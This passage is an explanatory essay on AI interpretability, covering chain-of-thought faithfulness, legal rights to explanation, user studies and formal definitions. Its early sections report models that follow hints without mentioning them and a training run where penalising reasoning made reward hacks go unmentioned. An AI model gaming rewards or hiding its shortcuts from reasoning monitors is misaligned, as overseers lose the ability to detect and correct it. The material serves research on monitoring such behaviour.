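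The rates also depend on the kind of hint. Across the 12 models, the reasoning included a mention of the hint 35.5% of the time when the hint appealed to consistency, and 53.9% of the time when it invited the model to agree with the user. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness figure for a model's reasoning would therefore mean little without a description of the hints.

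The measured rate also depends on how a study decides what counts as mentioning a hint. Young compared three automatic methods on the same 10,276 cases, and their rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that invited agreement with the user, the methods' verdicts matched little more often than they would have by chance. This variation is too small to explain the gap between 39.7% and 89.9%, but small differences between models may not be meaningful.

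In a count of keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The gap may also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

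The 39% mention rate measures only how often the model's written steps mentioned the hint in cases where the hint changed the answer. The rest of the reasoning may be accurate, so the rate doesn't mean that 61% of the reasoning is false. But leaving out the hint matters to anyone who wants to know why the model chose D, because without the hint it would have chosen something else.

### When the model needs its steps

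The hint experiments may make written reasoning look worse than it is, because a model can follow a hint such as "the answer is D" without working anything out. A harder hint might give the number of the right option as 38 × 47 − 1,783. A model that can't calculate this in one pass has to write out the multiplication to get option 3, so anyone reading its reasoning will see that it used the hint.

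Dhoot tested this idea on 11 models from six families, following earlier work by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but did so at close to the baseline rate when the hint required calculation. Unfaithful reasoning was therefore mostly a problem on easy tasks, where the model could answer without writing out its steps.

Researchers can also check directly whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing the text and letting the model continue. If someone changes 1,410 to 1,400 in the multiplication example and the model then answers 1,682, it must have used the changed number. If it still answers 1,692, it may have calculated the total some other way or corrected the mistake. Young describes such experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. The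 answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

A model's dependence on its written steps is good evidence that they are part of its computation, but it can't show that the text mentions every cause of the answer. A model might need to write out a long calculation and still leave out why it chose that calculation. Which tasks require written steps also changes as models improve. Claude 3.5 Haiku needed none for 36 + 59, and a more capable model may need none for a problem that Haiku needs a page to solve.

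For some problems, researchers can guarantee that the answer follows from the written steps. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a computer program, then ran the program to get the answer. Anyone who can read the program can follow every step to the answer. But the program doesn't show how the model came to write it, and Young notes that the method fails for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code.

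Written reasoning can also be useful without being complete. Baker and colleagues argue that someone watching for dangerous behaviour only needs the text to correlate with that behaviour. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, and written reasoning often meets it. But the way a model is trained can weaken the correlation.

### Penalising what the model writes

Google found an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of reward hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

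Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% during training. If those signs track the actual number of shortcuts, then every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, even though a person reading the reasoning would have seen shortcuts mentioned much less.

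For example, suppose a solution that passes the tests earns 1 point, and the grader takes off half a point if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. On a problem the model can't solve properly, an honest attempt earns 0, a shortcut it mentions earns 0.5, and a shortcut it doesn't mention earns 1. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but in this example it only discourages mentioning them.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence is decent for a small experiment, but two runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be in other models.

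The result is a problem for any definition of interpretability that requires only understandable terms. Written reasoning meets that requirement almost automatically because it is already in plain language. By the end of Google's run, the text was still readable and contained less that would worry a reader, but it had become a worse guide to what the model did. A definition therefore has to require faithfulness separately, and developers can't assume that rewarding readable reasoning will also make it faithful.

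Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can break such a policy by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the grader in around 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such accident at the company. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, argues that the mistake makes the model's reasoning harder to trust, whether or not anyone has measured a change.

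Leaving shortcuts in the reasoning unpunished may not be enough to keep it accurate either. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, reinforcement learning increased the use of hints, but the rate of mentioning them stayed below 2%. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute told models about weaknesses in a coding test and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so during training. The reasoning matched what the model did in one run but not in another, which differed by including a KL penalty, a common term in the training formula that keeps a model's output close to what it would have written before. The original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty may have kept the reasoning looking ordinary while the solutions changed.

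## Whose understanding counts, and how it is measured

A model's written reasoning is in plain language, but some readers will understand it better than others. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability by what "a human" can understand without specifying which human, and most other definitions are just as vague. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a patient, so anyone who wants to measure interpretability has to choose a reader first.

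### What different readers need

Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* names several audiences for explanations: developers, professionals who work alongside a system, and the people its outputs affect. Regulators also need explanations to check that a system complies with the law.

Different people would ask different things about the pneumonia card. An engineer would want to know where the minus 2 for asthma came from. A doctor would want to know whether the card accounts for something she has just noticed, and she has perhaps a minute to find out. A regulator with several weeks might check whether the card works equally well for men and women. A patient sent home would want to know why, and whether to object.

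Some of these questions aren't about the model's calculations. Mittelstadt describes a scheme from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute with six types of explanation. One gives the rationale for a decision. The others cover who is responsible for the system, what data it used, and what its makers did about fairness, safety and social impact. For example, a patient who wants to complain may need the name of the responsible person more than the model's weights.

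Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a reader's time and expertise affect which explanation will work. Experts group details into larger units, which psychologists call cognitive chunks. A clinician may think of autism and ADHD as two developmental conditions, where a layperson sees two unrelated words. An explanation with ten items might therefore feel like three items to the clinician and ten to her patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expect that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model over a smaller, more opaque one if the larger model confirms facts they know. If so, the shortest explanation isn't always the most interpretable.

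They offered these ideas as hypotheses for experiments to test, but practitioners already run into the problem. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% reported difficulty explaining the results to end users. The people who produce an explanation usually understand it, so they are poor judges of whether others will.

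### Gist and detail

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, bases its distinction between interpretability and explainability on psychology, mainly fuzzy-trace theory. According to this theory, people who see a piece of information store it in several forms at once, including a verbatim representation that keeps the details and gists that keep only the meaning. When people make decisions, they prefer the least precise form that still distinguishes the options.

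Broniatowski distinguishes an interpretation, which gives the reader the gist of an output, from an explanation, which describes the mechanism that produced it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the software has detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

His medical example is a model that estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's sore throat is bacterial, and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation would list the patient's symptoms and the weight of each, and show how they add up to that probability. An interpretation for the doctor would be that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, may have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by contributing to antibiotic resistance.

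The second version is easier to act on, but it contains more of the designer's opinion, because somebody had to decide that 5% to 10% means "very unlikely". Broniatowski notes that an experienced doctor might still prescribe, because the patient is especially vulnerable or because it is "better to be safe than sorry". A doctor who gets only the gist would find it harder to recognize such a case.

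Getting the gist can take expertise too. Broniatowski imagines several programs that classify online accounts, half of them malicious and half harmless. One program is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would prefer the first, but a computer scientist would see that it is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that swapping the second program's labels would make it 73.3% accurate.

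Personality matters as well as skill, since some people enjoy working through details and others prefer intuition. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability or explainability can apply to everyone, though researchers might define one for a particular audience if they know how its skills and traits vary. This conclusion seems right whether or not fuzzy-trace theory is the best account of how people think. Much of the evidence he cites comes from studies of medical and financial risk, and he describes the direct evidence for separating interpretation from explanation as preliminary.

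### The reader in standards and law

Two documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability without specifying who has to do the understanding. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard for AI terminology, defines it as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 report on testing AI systems, defines explainability as the level of understanding of how a system reached a given result, and interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. Many practitioners distinguish the two words in the same way.

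The European Union's AI Act is more specific, and whose understanding matters depends on the article. Article 13, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants. It requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that deployers can understand, including the system's expected accuracy and known risks.

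This still leaves a wide range of readers. Deployers include both a large bank with a team of statisticians and a small firm that buys a program to sort job applications. The article calls for "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" and doesn't mention weights, rules or any particular method. A provider might be able to comply with good documentation and a clear display, without anyone following the model's steps.

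Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, but only where no other EU law already provides it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

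Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the decision, and the model's output may be only part of that decision. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of a low credit score and an employee's doubts about the applicant's business plan. A perfect account of how the model calculated the score would leave out the employee's doubts.

Neither article is fully in effect yet. In July 2026 an EU amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postponed Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

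It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It isn't in the postponed part of the Act, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

### A refused phone contract

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this phrase means.

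The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, because a credit-assessment firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the firm sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Viennese court that referred the case found strong signs that this information was wrong. The information suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

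An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought that CK should receive her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

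In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that a firm can't meet its obligation merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However complex the calculation, the firm must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how the firm used the data.

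The judges chose this standard because the GDPR allows people to contest automated decisions and give their own point of view, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons. For a credit profile like CK's, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. On the pneumonia card, this would be "without asthma you would have scored 5 points, and the card would have labelled you high-risk". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this kind of counterfactual explanation in 2017.

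Under the ruling, then, more detail does not always make a decision more interpretable. Someone simulating a model needs an account of every step, but that account would be useless to most applicants. The words "actually applied" also require faithfulness, which many definitions of interpretability leave out. Broniatowski quotes similar wording from the American credit rules, about factors "actually considered or scored".

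An explanation short enough for a reader like CK to understand is probably too short for her to check, and the first account she received seems to have been wrong. The expert's list would have been better for checking, at least for a reader with some mathematics. The court partly addresses this problem by bringing in another reader. If a firm claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the applicant may see.

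| Text | The reader | What the reader should be able to do or know |
|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski, on interpretation | The system's user | Grasp what an output means for her goals |
| Broniatowski, on explanation | Usually a technical practitioner | Know how the system produced an output |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | "Humans" | Understand the important factors behind a result |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Interpret the output and use it appropriately |
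| AI Act, Article 86 | The person a decision affects | Know the system's role and the decision's main elements |
| CJEU, on the GDPR | The person whose data the system used | Understand the procedure well enough to contest the decision |

### Three levels of evaluation

Once someone has chosen a reader and a purpose, they can test whether an explanation works. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation that differ in how closely they resemble real use.

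In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. To test the pneumonia card this way, researchers would give it to doctors deciding which patients to admit, and see whether those who can read the weights catch more of the card's mistakes than those who see only its labels. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanation with one a person wrote, since an explanation may help a little and still be much worse than a colleague's. These studies give the strongest evidence, but doctors' time is expensive.

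Human-grounded evaluation tests real people on a simpler task. Researchers might ask members of the public to work out what the card would say about imaginary patients. They can recruit far more people this way and vary one thing at a time, such as the length of the explanation or the time allowed. The results will carry over to doctors only if the simple task keeps whatever makes the real one difficult.

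Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no experiments on people. The researcher calculates a proxy measure, such as the number of rules in a list or the depth of a tree, and treats models with lower numbers as more interpretable. The card has three weights and a threshold, so it would score very well. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this appropriate mainly when earlier experiments have shown that people understand that type of model. They also accept it for early-stage methods, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

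Proxy measures are convenient but hard to compare with one another. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few input variables with one that uses few prototypes, or typical examples. A photograph of a typical patient contains much more information than the word "asthma", so five prototypes aren't equivalent to five input variables. Only an experiment with people could establish how many input variables are equivalent to one prototype.

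They suggest connecting the levels with a large table, with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well the method helped people with the task, such as how much a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Statistical methods could then look for the underlying factors that make some explanations work, much as a shop predicts what a customer will like from other customers' purchases. Every cell requires a study in a real application, though, and few researchers run even one. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in only 11% of the explainability papers they analysed from three leading machine-learning conferences.

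In the meantime, Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match their evidence to their claims, much as Lipton does. Someone who claims only to have found shorter rule lists can just count the rules.

### Testing a reader on the pneumonia card

Human-grounded studies need a task with a right answer. Asking people which of two explanations is better measures plausibility, and people may prefer the wrong one. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two tests that depend less on personal preference.

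In forward simulation, the reader gets an explanation and a new input, and has to predict the model's output. A test question for the pneumonia card might be:

*The card gives 2 points for being over 65, 3 for low blood pressure and minus 2 for asthma. It labels a patient high-risk at 4 points or more. What will it say about a 70-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma?*

The patient has 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 points, so the right answer is "not high-risk". A doctor who ignores the card and uses her medical knowledge would probably answer "high-risk". Her answer may be better for the patient, but it is wrong here, because the question is about the model.

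In counterfactual simulation, the reader also sees the output and has to say what would change it:

*The card says that a 50-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma is not high-risk. What would have to be different for it to say "high-risk"?*

This patient has 3 − 2 = 1 point. Either being over 65 or not having asthma would raise the total to 3, which is not enough, so both would have to change. Someone who has learned only that asthma lowers the score would get this wrong.

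A raw percentage of correct answers can be misleading. Only one of the eight kinds of patient is high-risk, so if a forward test includes each kind once, a person who always answers "not high-risk" gets seven out of eight, or 87.5%, without reading the card. The researcher can make half the questions about high-risk patients, which reduces this score to 50%. She also needs a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation:

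effect of the explanation = accuracy with it − accuracy without it

If readers answer 90% of questions correctly with the card and 60% without it, the card raises their accuracy by 30 percentage points. It might help people who already know the model well less, and people who can't do simple subtraction under pressure even less.

An explanation can also contain the answer to the test question. "Because she has asthma, the card doesn't label her high-risk" states the output, so a reader can repeat it without understanding anything. A fair test has to remove the explanation before asking the question, or ask about a different patient.

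### What people can do with a simpler model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiments on this subject, in which 3,800 people recruited online, 1,250 of them for the first experiment, estimated apartment prices. Participants saw details of New York apartments and a model's predicted prices. The model used either two input variables or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw only a black box. The predictions were essentially the same in every version, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

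For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-variable model were best at guessing its predictions, so that version was the most interpretable by the standard of forward simulation.

But participants didn't follow its predictions more closely than those of the other versions, and seeing the weights made them worse at correcting large errors. For example, the model predicted far too high a price for a test apartment with an unusual combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see how the model worked were less likely to move their own estimates away from that mistake. The researchers suspected information overload, and Broniatowski also reports the result that way. Participants busy with the weights may not have noticed that the apartment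 was unusual.

The participants were paid a small amount to estimate prices online. An estate agent might have spotted the three bathrooms immediately, with or without the weights. The experiments still show that predicting a model and catching its errors are different abilities, and that a display can improve one while damaging the other, so a researcher who measures only simulation can't assume that people will also catch errors.

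Other experiments have looked at what makes an explanation slow to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited about 900 people online and showed them sets of rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of aliens, which were imaginary so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants had to work out the answer the rules gave, check a suggested answer, or decide whether changing the input would change the answer.

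The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same variable appeared. People generally answered more slowly as complexity increased, and new concepts slowed them down more than repeated variables did. The pattern was similar across the tasks and for both food and medicine.

The pneumonia card could be rewritten with a new concept: "a patient is *fragile* if she is over 65 and has low blood pressure; a fragile patient without asthma is high-risk". This version has the same content as "over 65, low blood pressure, no asthma", but the reader has to learn what "fragile" means and go back to check it. A count of input variables would rate the two versions equally. An expert who uses the concept every day might not be slowed down, so these results also depend on the reader.

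### Whether explanations help people predict a model

The apartment experiments compared simpler models with more complicated ones. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether post-hoc explanations help people to predict a model that they can't follow directly. They compared LIME, three other methods and a combination of all four on two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone had a high income.

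They used both forward and counterfactual simulation, and collected more than 2,100 answers from students with some training in computing or statistics. In the forward test, participants predicted the model's outputs, studied examples with explanations, and then predicted again. They saw no explanations while answering, so they couldn't read the output off them. The model was wrong on half the questions, so knowing the true answer didn't help participants predict its output.

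Very few of the methods clearly helped. LIME improved people's predictions for the table of personal data by about 11 percentage points, but there was no clear evidence that it helped with film reviews. A prototype-based method helped in the counterfactual test. For most other combinations of method and task, it was unclear whether the explanation had any effect. With so many comparisons and a fairly small group of students, the study may have missed some useful effects, but it would probably have detected large and consistent ones.

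Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped them. This is a problem for anyone who evaluates explanations by asking users whether they like them. It is also a reason for caution about the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which 44.1% of practitioners said that explanation methods had helped them significantly and another 32.4% said moderately. Only 11.8% had run a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

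The practitioners could still be right that explanations helped them. Most wanted explanations so they could understand patterns in data, increase trust or debug a model, and an explanation can help someone find a bug without helping them predict the model's next output. But their answers are evidence that they felt helped, not that they did the task measurably better.

### Language models as stand-in readers

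Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers now give the test to a language model, which can answer thousands of questions overnight. They show it an explanation and a new input, ask it to predict what the explained model will do, and score its answers as they would a person's.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI did this on a large scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and guessed how active the neuron would be at each word. The description's score depended on how well the guesses correlated with the neuron's real activity. The researchers repeated this for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Most descriptions scored poorly,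 and just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

No research team could have asked people to read 307,200 descriptions and guess the activity word by word. The method also makes explanations easy to compare, because they all get the same reader, whereas an experiment with people has to allow for some participants being tired or better at arithmetic than others.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach to compare explanation methods in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark built around questions on topics such as ethical reasoning. A language model tried to predict another model's answers, with or without explanations. Averaged over all topics, no method did better than having no explanation. This agrees with the disappointing results from people, but the predicting model may also have been bad at using explanations that a person would have found helpful.

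A stand-in can also score well on an explanation that people can't use. Suppose an explanation consists of the ten thousand weights of the imaginary neural network from earlier. A language model that can write and run code could use them to calculate every output exactly, and would get a perfect score in forward simulation. The same explanation would be useless to a nurse. If the stand-in's score defined interpretability, almost any model with published weights would count as interpretable, given a capable enough stand-in.

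A stand-in may also succeed without using the explanation. It has probably learned from much of the same text as the model it is predicting, so it can often predict that model's answer by producing its own. This makes a comparison group that doesn't get the explanation even more important than it is with people. If the stand-in is right 80% of the time without an explanation and 82% with it, the explanation has added only 2 percentage points.

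In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, a test with a language model is a proxy measure because no person takes part. Researchers can check whether it is a good proxy by giving some of the same questions to the intended readers and seeing whether the explanations that help the model most also help the readers most. They would have to repeat the check for a different audience, since a model that resembles a computer-science student may not resemble someone who was refused a loan. They would also have to repeat it when they switch to a more capable model, which might be able to use explanations that the old one couldn't.

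Sometimes the language model is the intended reader, as when a company uses one AI system to check another. The test then measures what the company needs to know, which is whether one system can use information about the other. A high score would not show whether a person could understand the explanation.

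## Attempts at a formal definition

If interpretability had a formula, a computer could measure it, or train a model to have it, without anyone reading an explanation. Each formula proposed so far replaces the reader with a proxy, such as a limit on size, a running time or a second function that reasons as the person would. The choice of proxy largely determines which models count as interpretable.

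### A constraint or penalty in training

The simplest proposal adds a condition to ordinary training. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, trace the idea to Rudin and write it as

minimise L(f_θ(x), y), such that f is interpretable for h

where L is the loss and h is the reader. A computer can't apply the condition until someone replaces "interpretable" with something it can calculate, such as "has at most five rules". The engineer can also turn the limit into a penalty:

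minimise (error rate) + λ × (number of rules)

Here λ (lambda) is the amount of accuracy she would give up to have one rule fewer.

Suppose she has three rule lists for the same hospital records. One has 3 rules and gets 12% of cases wrong, one has 10 rules and gets 11% wrong, and one has 40 rules and gets 10.5% wrong. A limit of five rules leaves only the shortest list. With a penalty, the winner depends on λ:

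| Penalty per rule | 3 rules | 10 rules | 40 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | **13.5** | 16 | 30.5 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 12.3 | **12** | 14.5 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 12.03 | 11.1 | **10.9** |

CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, balances errors against length in this way. But a penalty encourages a property without guaranteeing it. In controlled tests, Barbiero and colleagues found that properties they added to the loss held only approximately, and only on data like the training data. The same properties held for every input when they built them into the model's structure.

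The formula is useful because it gives simplicity an explicit weight. But it measures simplicity by counting rules, as if every rule were equally hard to read, and Lage and colleagues found that newly defined concepts slow readers down more than repeated variables do. Rudin herself has written that sparsity, the use of few variables or rules, helps in some fields and not in others. The formula can therefore be used to train an interpretable model only after someone has decided what makes a model interpretable.

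### Agreement between two systems

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, put a second system in the reader's place. A person and a model both take in information and produce an output, so the two can be compared. If only the outputs are visible, system B is δ-interpretable by system A for an input x when

dist(f_A(x), f_B(x)) < δ

The left side is the distance between the two outputs, and δ (delta) is a small number chosen in advance. If a model puts a patient's risk at 5% and a doctor puts it at 8%, the model is interpretable to her for that patient when δ is 5 percentage points, but not when it is 2.

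When the intermediate results are also visible, a stricter version compares steps as well as final results. For every intermediate result in B, A must produce one within δ of it, in the same order, though A may also have extra steps.

The pneumonia card shows the difference. For the 72-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma, the running total goes 2, 5, 3, and the label is "not high-risk". A nurse who adds up the points in that order gets the same numbers. A nurse who has memorised that "high-risk" means "over 65, low blood pressure, no asthma" gives the same label without calculating a total, so the card is interpretable to her only in the first sense. The stricter version can also be too strict, because it excludes a nurse who subtracts the asthma points first. Her running total goes −2, 0, 3, which doesn't match, although she is plainly following the card.

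Pan and Zhang also define a degree of interpretability, u, as the share of inputs on which the condition holds. A doctor who ignores asthma agrees with the card's label for seven of the eight kinds of patient, so u is 7/8. Someone who answers "not high-risk" every time also gets a u of 7/8.

Ideally, a model would match a human process exactly, at every step and on every input. Pan and Zhang concede that nobody can write down the human process. A person may recognise a handwritten 4 as two crossing strokes, as one stroke attached to a plus sign, or at a glance. There may be infinitely many such processes, nobody can describe them all, and little is known about how the brain carries them out. Pan and Zhang therefore train a network one layer at a time, show a user what each unit responds to, and keep the units the user finds meaningful. This is a reasonable way to build a network, but it replaces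 the definition with a user's opinion, which is closer to a test of plausibility than to a measurement of how well the model matches a human process.

The formula also mistakes agreement for understanding. A doctor who has read the card knows why it doesn't label the 72-year-old high-risk, but she would admit the patient herself. Her output differs from the card's, so by the formula she doesn't understand it. The formula would work better if f_A were her prediction of the card's output, as in forward simulation, but Pan and Zhang use f_A to mean how she would recognise or decide the case herself.

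### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, avoid describing the reader's thinking. They start from questions a reader might ask and measure how hard it is for a computer to answer them. Their models have yes-or-no inputs and outputs, like the card, and the main questions are:

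- What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to alter the output?
- What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees this output, whatever the other inputs are? This set is a minimum sufficient reason.
- If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a "yes"?

Changing one input, asthma, is enough to change the 72-year-old's label to high-risk. Asthma alone is also a sufficient reason for her current label, since no patient with asthma can score more than 3. If we know only that a patient is over 65, the other two inputs have four possible combinations, one of which makes her high-risk.

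One class of models is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering that question about its models is a problem in a lower complexity class. A problem counts as easy if the time a computer needs to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The comparisons assume that no such method exists, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

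| Question | Decision trees | Linear models with a cut-off | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the output | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that suffices | NP-complete | Easy | Harder than NP-complete |
| Whether a given set of inputs suffices | Easy | Easy | As hard as NP-complete |
| Number of ways to get a "yes" | Easy | As hard as any counting problem of this type | As hard as any counting problem of this type |

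The first row is easy for a linear model because each input moves the total by a fixed amount. A computer can rank the inputs by how far changing each one would move the total towards the cut-off, then change them in that order until the output flips. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so ranking the inputs individually doesn't work.

These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than networks. They don't settle whether trees or linear models are more interpretable, because counting is easier for trees and finding the smallest sufficient set is easier for linear models. Counting is easy for linear models too if their weights are small whole numbers, as on the pneumonia card. Using a finer measure of difficulty and a further unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues show that a certain type of network is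 more interpretable with 6 layers than with 36.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) later reported that some types of explanation can be prohibitively hard to compute even for models that people call interpretable. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied models that add up a separate function of each input variable, similar to the readable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built. Finding the smallest sufficient set is easy when each variable has only a few possible values. With continuous variables, it stays easy if the functions are smooth curves but becomes hard if they are small neural networks or collections of trees. Recording age in years instead of as "over 65" could therefore change how interpretable a model is by this definition.

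Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that explaining a whole model can be easier than explaining one output. They used a looser kind of sufficient reason, in which the chosen inputs only have to make the output likely. Finding such a set of inputs from which none can be removed is NP-hard for a single output, even for a decision tree. Finding one for a model's average behaviour is easy for decision trees, and also for neural networks if the average is over a fixed set of records.

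The card shows why. Suppose all eight kinds of patient are equally common. Before anything is known about the 72-year-old, the chance that a random patient gets the same label as she does is 7/8. Among patients over 65 it is only 3/4, and among those who also have low blood pressure it is 1/2. Once her asthma is known it is 1. Knowing more can make her output less certain, so a computer can't find a good set just by dropping one input at a time. Now take the average of this chance over all eight kinds of patient:

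| Inputs known | For the 72-year-old | Average over all patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| Age | 0.75 | 0.813 |
| Age and blood pressure | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The average never falls when another input becomes known, so a computer can start with all the inputs and remove them one by one, keeping any whose removal would lower the average below the target.

Computational complexity allows exact, provable comparisons, based on questions that patients and doctors do ask. But it measures how long a computer needs to answer them. A computer can quickly find the smallest input change that alters the output of a decision tree with a million leaves, though no person could read the tree. The definition also compares classes of models in the worst case, so it can't rank two particular networks. Barceló and colleagues offer it as a test of whether a formal measure agrees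 with what people already believe, not as the definitive notion of interpretability, and they acknowledge that the answer depends on the choice of questions.

### Short descriptions

Another family of definitions measures the length of an explanation. Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to a model's description length, roughly the size of the shortest text that specifies it. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, develop this into a formula:

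total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

Both lengths are in bits. The first measures the explanation's complexity, and the second measures its lack of faithfulness. For the pneumonia card, "high-risk if over 65 with low blood pressure" is short but wrong for one of the eight kinds of patient. Naming one case out of eight takes 3 bits, so the correction is about 3 bits long. Adding "and no asthma" makes the explanation longer but removes the need for a correction.

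In ordinary statistics, an analyst minimises the total of complexity and error, because the data are noisy and she can't tell which errors matter. A researcher who has the whole model doesn't face that noise, so Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that reaches it. They also require the explanation of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part does, within a tolerance. This rules out calling every part "a mathematical function", which is true and very short but too vague to reconstruct anything from.

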